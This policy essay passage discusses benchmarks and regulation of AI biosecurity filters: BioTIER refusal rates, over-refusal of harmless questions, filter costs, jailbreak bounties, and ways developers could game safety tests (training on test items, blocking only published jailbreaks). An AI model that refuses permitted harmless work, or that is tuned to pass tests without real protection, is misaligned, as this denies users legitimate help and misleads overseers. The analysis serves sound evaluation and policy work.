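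*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) shows how a common test can reveal differences between models. Experts wrote 398 dangerous biology questions that a model should refuse to answer for ordinary users and 144 harmless ones, many on closely related subjects, that it should answer. The researchers put all of them to 52 models from ten developers, without jailbreaks. Refusal rates on the dangerous questions ranged from 5.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98 percent of the harmless questions, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3 percent.

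The researchers tested four models again on July 2, 2026, only weeks after the first round.

| Model | Dangerous questions refused, first test | Dangerous questions refused, July test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

None of the four changed by more than about 2 points on the harmless questions. A certificate issued in May could therefore have been out of date by July, so a regulator would have to repeat the test while the model was in use.

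Even a shared test does not settle how many false refusals are acceptable. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which tested AI agents on routine research and on tasks with hidden dangers, found that refusal rates varied widely between developers and concluded that developers had reached no consensus on how much research value to give up for safety. Rankings can depend on this choice, as Grok 4.20's first BioTIER result beats Sonnet 4.6's if refusing dangerous questions and answering harmless ones count equally, but loses if refusing dangerous questions counts double. Artificial Analysis gives refusals more weight in its index because the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. A regulator for a hospital's research assistant might reasonably choose a different weighting.

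### Disclosure, prizes and purchases

Disclosure rules require less agreement than a pass mark does. Amodei wants governments to begin with transparency requirements and write more specific laws once the risks are clearer, though he thinks the time for a law on bioweapons may be close. A useful disclosure rule would have to define each figure developers must report, because they currently calculate overhead as a share of different totals. It could also require the data needed for a learning curve for filters, including computing, traffic and error rates.

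Anthropic considers its actual overheads commercially sensitive, so a regulator could collect such figures in confidence and publish only the yearly change. Refusal rates are less sensitive, but they have to cover both dangerous and harmless requests, because a developer that published only its false refusals would have a reason to loosen its filter.

Prizes can use the same measurements. A government could offer a prize for the first filter that stops 95 percent of a hidden set of attacks, blocks at most 0.1 percent of harmless requests and increases computing by at most 1 percent. The judges would need a pass mark for each measurement, but they would not need a formula for combining the three into a single score.

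Some developers already pay for successful attacks on their models. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete ways to report jailbreaks, and that both pay rewards for those involving weapons of mass destruction. But developers often dispute how serious a finding is and set their own deadlines for fixing it. Anthropic has drafted a scale that grades cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4, and the grade depends on the tools attackers already have. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that reveals a major software flaw is severe while nobody knows of the flaw, but scores zero once every security scanner can find it. A fixed payment for each jailbreak would not reflect that change.

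A purchase commitment rewards developers that already meet a standard. In 2009 a group of governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for pneumococcal vaccines that met set requirements, so manufacturers knew they would have buyers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* proposes that governments require FAR.AI's standard when they buy AI services. The requirement would influence companies that want government contracts, but not a developer that gives its model away.

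### How developers could game a test

Once contracts or market access depend on a score, developers have reasons to raise it without improving protection. They could train a model to refuse the test questions, or block published jailbreaks but not close variations of them. Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them because developers tend to block the exact versions that circulate widely. A company could also submit its strictest service for testing while selling a less strict one elsewhere, which is a good reason to report each version separately, as GovAI proposes.

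Testers can make this harder. Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that they don't end up in training data, and FAR.AI held back some of its attacks. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, gives developers only summary results and forbids them to train on its tests. It also adds marker strings to its questions and checks whether any have leaked.

But secrecy makes the tests harder to check. If a developer fails a hidden test, outsiders cannot tell whether the questions were fair. Some testers also have a financial interest in which tests governments adopt. SecureBio (2026) reports that the European Commission chose it to develop biological tests in support of the EU's AI law, as part of a consortium led by FAR.AI that also includes GovAI. All three have proposed or built common standards or tests. Their expertise is a good reason to hire them, but another body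 should review their questions and grading.

### Whether cheaper filters would spread

Amodei argues that cost threatens existing safeguards because no law requires companies to keep their filters. He fears a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by dropping its filter whatever the others do, even though all might prefer that everyone keep one. A company that drops its filter saves money, but most of the harm from an attack would fall on other people.

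A small share of costs can be a large share of profits. Suppose a company has $100 million in revenue, spends $50 million on inference and makes a profit of $10 million. If its filter accounts for 5 percent of the inference cost, about Amodei's figure for some Claude models, dropping it raises profit by $2.5 million, or 25 percent. At 1 percent of the inference cost, the gain is $500,000, or 5 percent. Cheaper filters therefore weaken the incentive to drop them, but they don't remove it. A company that drops its filter also stops annoying customers with false refusals, which may be worth more than the savings on computing.

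FAR.AI's results suggest that the price of computing does not explain the differences in security among the leading developers' models. Two of the four models it tested in July were far easier to break than the other two, although developers had publicly described the defenses and all four companies could presumably have afforded the computing. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* concludes that security is "a choice, not a limit of technology".

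That conclusion is too strong, because a published design still takes work to copy. Timm and colleagues attribute the best safeguards to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. A company that started later would need engineers, training data and red teams, which may cost much more than the computing. FAR.AI's results show that cheap computing is not enough, but the full cost may still matter.

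The BioTIER results are better evidence that developers' decisions matter. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on dangerous questions rose by 28 percentage points within weeks, and the share of refusals that came from filters outside the model rose from zero to almost 100 percent. Google had apparently added or switched on a filter, with little effect on harmless questions. The filter may have taken months to build, but a model can be on sale for some time before its developer applies the protection. Anthropic protects some of its models more than others. Its most capable models refused more than 90 percent of the dangerous questions, while Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 refused 28 percent. Marshall and colleagues attribute this to a company policy that reserves the strongest safeguards for the most capable models. Cost may also have played a part, since the same filter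 raises the cost of a cheaper model by a larger percentage.

GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 refused fewer dangerous questions in July than in the first test, which is the kind of change Amodei fears. But nobody outside the companies knows why it happened, and saving money is only one possible reason.

A legal requirement would address both problems, since it would stop companies from dropping their filters and make companies without filters adopt them. Anthropic would benefit from such a law because it already pays for filters that some competitors lack, but the argument for the law doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives. A filter, like a scrubber, gives its owner little direct benefit, so lower costs alone are unlikely to make every developer adopt one. Lower costs would still help by making a requirement less burdensome for small developers and easier for legislators to pass.

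Even a strict requirement would not cover every model. DeepSeek-V3.1, whose parameters anyone can download, answered 379 of the 398 dangerous questions. A national law could stop companies from offering such a model as a service, but it could not recall copies that people already have. Amodei accepts that a full defense against biological weapons may require cooperation even between rival governments.
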